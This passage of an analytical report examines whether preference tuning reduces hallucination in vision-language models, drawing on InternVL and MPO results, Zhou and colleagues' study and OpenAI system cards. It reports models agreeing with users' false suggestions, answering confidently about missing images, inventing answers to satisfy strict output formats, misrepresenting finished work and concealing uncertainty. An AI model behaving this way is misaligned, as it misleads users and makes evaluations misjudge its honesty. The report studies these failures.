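MPO changed the rate by about half a point at most, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The same was true of a 30-billion-parameter version. MPO clearly improved reasoning but had no visible effect on hallucination in this test. The measure is fairly coarse, since it agreed with human judgements in only 74% of cases. It also counts outdated facts, but the rate for questions about objects alone changed by no more than 1.5 points at any model size.

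Between MPO and the end of Cascade RL, three of the four models became more likely to accept a user's false suggestion, which the overall rate does not show. On the relevant questions, the acceptance rate rose from 28.0% to 36.5% for the 8B model, from 31.0% to 39.0% for the 14B model and from 27.5% to 33.5% for the 38B model, but fell from 24.0% to 22.0% for the 30B model. Errors about object attributes fell slightly at all four sizes. The false-suggestion scores change in half-point steps, which implies about 200 questions, so each change could be noise, though increases in three of the four models suggest that the shift may be real.

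Zhou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness makes models more likely to agree with the user. Their InternVL results offer some support for this, but their Gemini results offer none because they had no version of Gemini from before its reinforcement learning to compare it with.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

OpenAI tested whether its closed models would answer questions about images they had not been given. It removed all the charts from CharXiv, a test with questions about scientific charts. A model passes by pointing out that the chart is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o3 failed on 87% of the questions and its successor, GPT-5 with reasoning, on 9%. In its announcement of GPT-5, OpenAI gave the o3 figure as 86.7% and described these failures as confident answers about images that were not there.

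OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content, such as an image, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. Because the test is so similar to the training, it is weak evidence of honesty in other situations. On AbstentionBench, which contains many kinds of unanswerable question, GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases where it should decline, compared with 44% for o3.

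The improvement did not last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for the next two versions, this time with separate results for questions that required a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer".

| Model, with reasoning | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 followed the required format when it conflicted with declining to answer. That accounts for the difference between the model's two scores, but not for the rise from 34.1% to 54% on questions with a lenient format. A developer who tests only whether answers follow the format would count an invented integer as a success. The earlier 9% for GPT-5 may not be strictly comparable, since OpenAI did not separate the questions by format in that report.

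GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on a broader measure, OpenAI's estimate of how often the model misled users in real traffic, which fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. If few conversations involve a missing image, a model can fail often in those conversations and still have a low overall rate.

Outside tests show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 failed on 68.5% of the questions that a model should decline, GPT-5.1 on 82.0% and GPT-5.2 on 85.5%. Their error rates on objects in supplied pictures were within one percentage point of each other (21.7%, 21.5% and 22.5%). A model can therefore become much worse at declining questions it can't answer while still describing real pictures about as well as before.

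The Decoder reports on an outside study in which models without an image scored higher on accuracy when they answered as if they had one than when the researchers told them to guess. The study included GPT-5.1 in this comparison.

### What the system cards mean by vision

The "Vision" sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) report how often the models respond safely to requests that combine text and an image to ask for disallowed content. They don't measure whether a model describes a picture correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.999 for hateful content, meaning that 99.9% of its responses were safe. The contents pages of the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 cards list no section on video or sound.

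GPT-5.6's hallucination test uses conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the user-reported errors much less often. The published result is useful evidence about factual accuracy, but it doesn't separate questions about images from the rest.

OpenAI also replays past conversations with a new model to predict how it will behave after release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about 30% fewer cases of misrepresenting finished work and 10% fewer of concealing uncertainty. But the method uses only conversations that are entirely text, so it can't show whether Sol hallucinates less about images.

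### Why a clean comparison is rare

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, a developer needs to run the same tests on two versions of a model that differ only in that stage. Ideally, the developer would also test a version trained only by imitation.

| Document | Comparison | Evidence about the preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| MPO paper (InternVL2) | Before, after, and imitation only | Clean for reasoning and POPE, weaker for free-form answers |
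| *InternVL3.5* | After each stage | Clean for reasoning; the hallucination figures come from outside |
| GPT-5 card | o3 with GPT-5 | A claim about new training, with no test of that training alone |
| GPT-5.2 card | GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 | None, since the models may differ in many ways |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards, vision sections | New model with earlier ones | None, and no measure of visual accuracy |

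Comparing finished models can lead readers to credit the wrong training stage for an improvement. InternVL3.5-8B beat InternVL3 by 9.3% on reasoning after instruction tuning, before preference tuning with MPO. Zhou and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32.7% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. They suggest that an emphasis on complex reasoning weakened the newer model's grounding in the image. That could be right, but the two models also differ in size and training data.

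A comparison of two training stages can give opposite results depending on whether the models reason before answering. The reinforcement-learning version of Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B hallucinated less than the instruction-tuned version when both answered directly (37.5% against 39.6%), but slightly more when both reasoned first (37.0% against 36.2%).

Developers also combine different training signals. In about three quarters of MPO's pairs, a known answer decided which response was better, so the stage taught correctness as much as preference. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with reinforcement learning for reasoning, rewards for admitting that a task was impossible, and a score that penalised flattery. Its training summaries don't describe a separate preference stage, so outsiders can't compare the model before and after preference tuning.

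Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the tests. Anyone can remove the images from CharXiv, which is public, but the percentages depend on which answers OpenAI's grading counts as deceptive. OpenAI also warns that its scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A difference between the scores in two system cards can therefore partly reflect changes to the older model.
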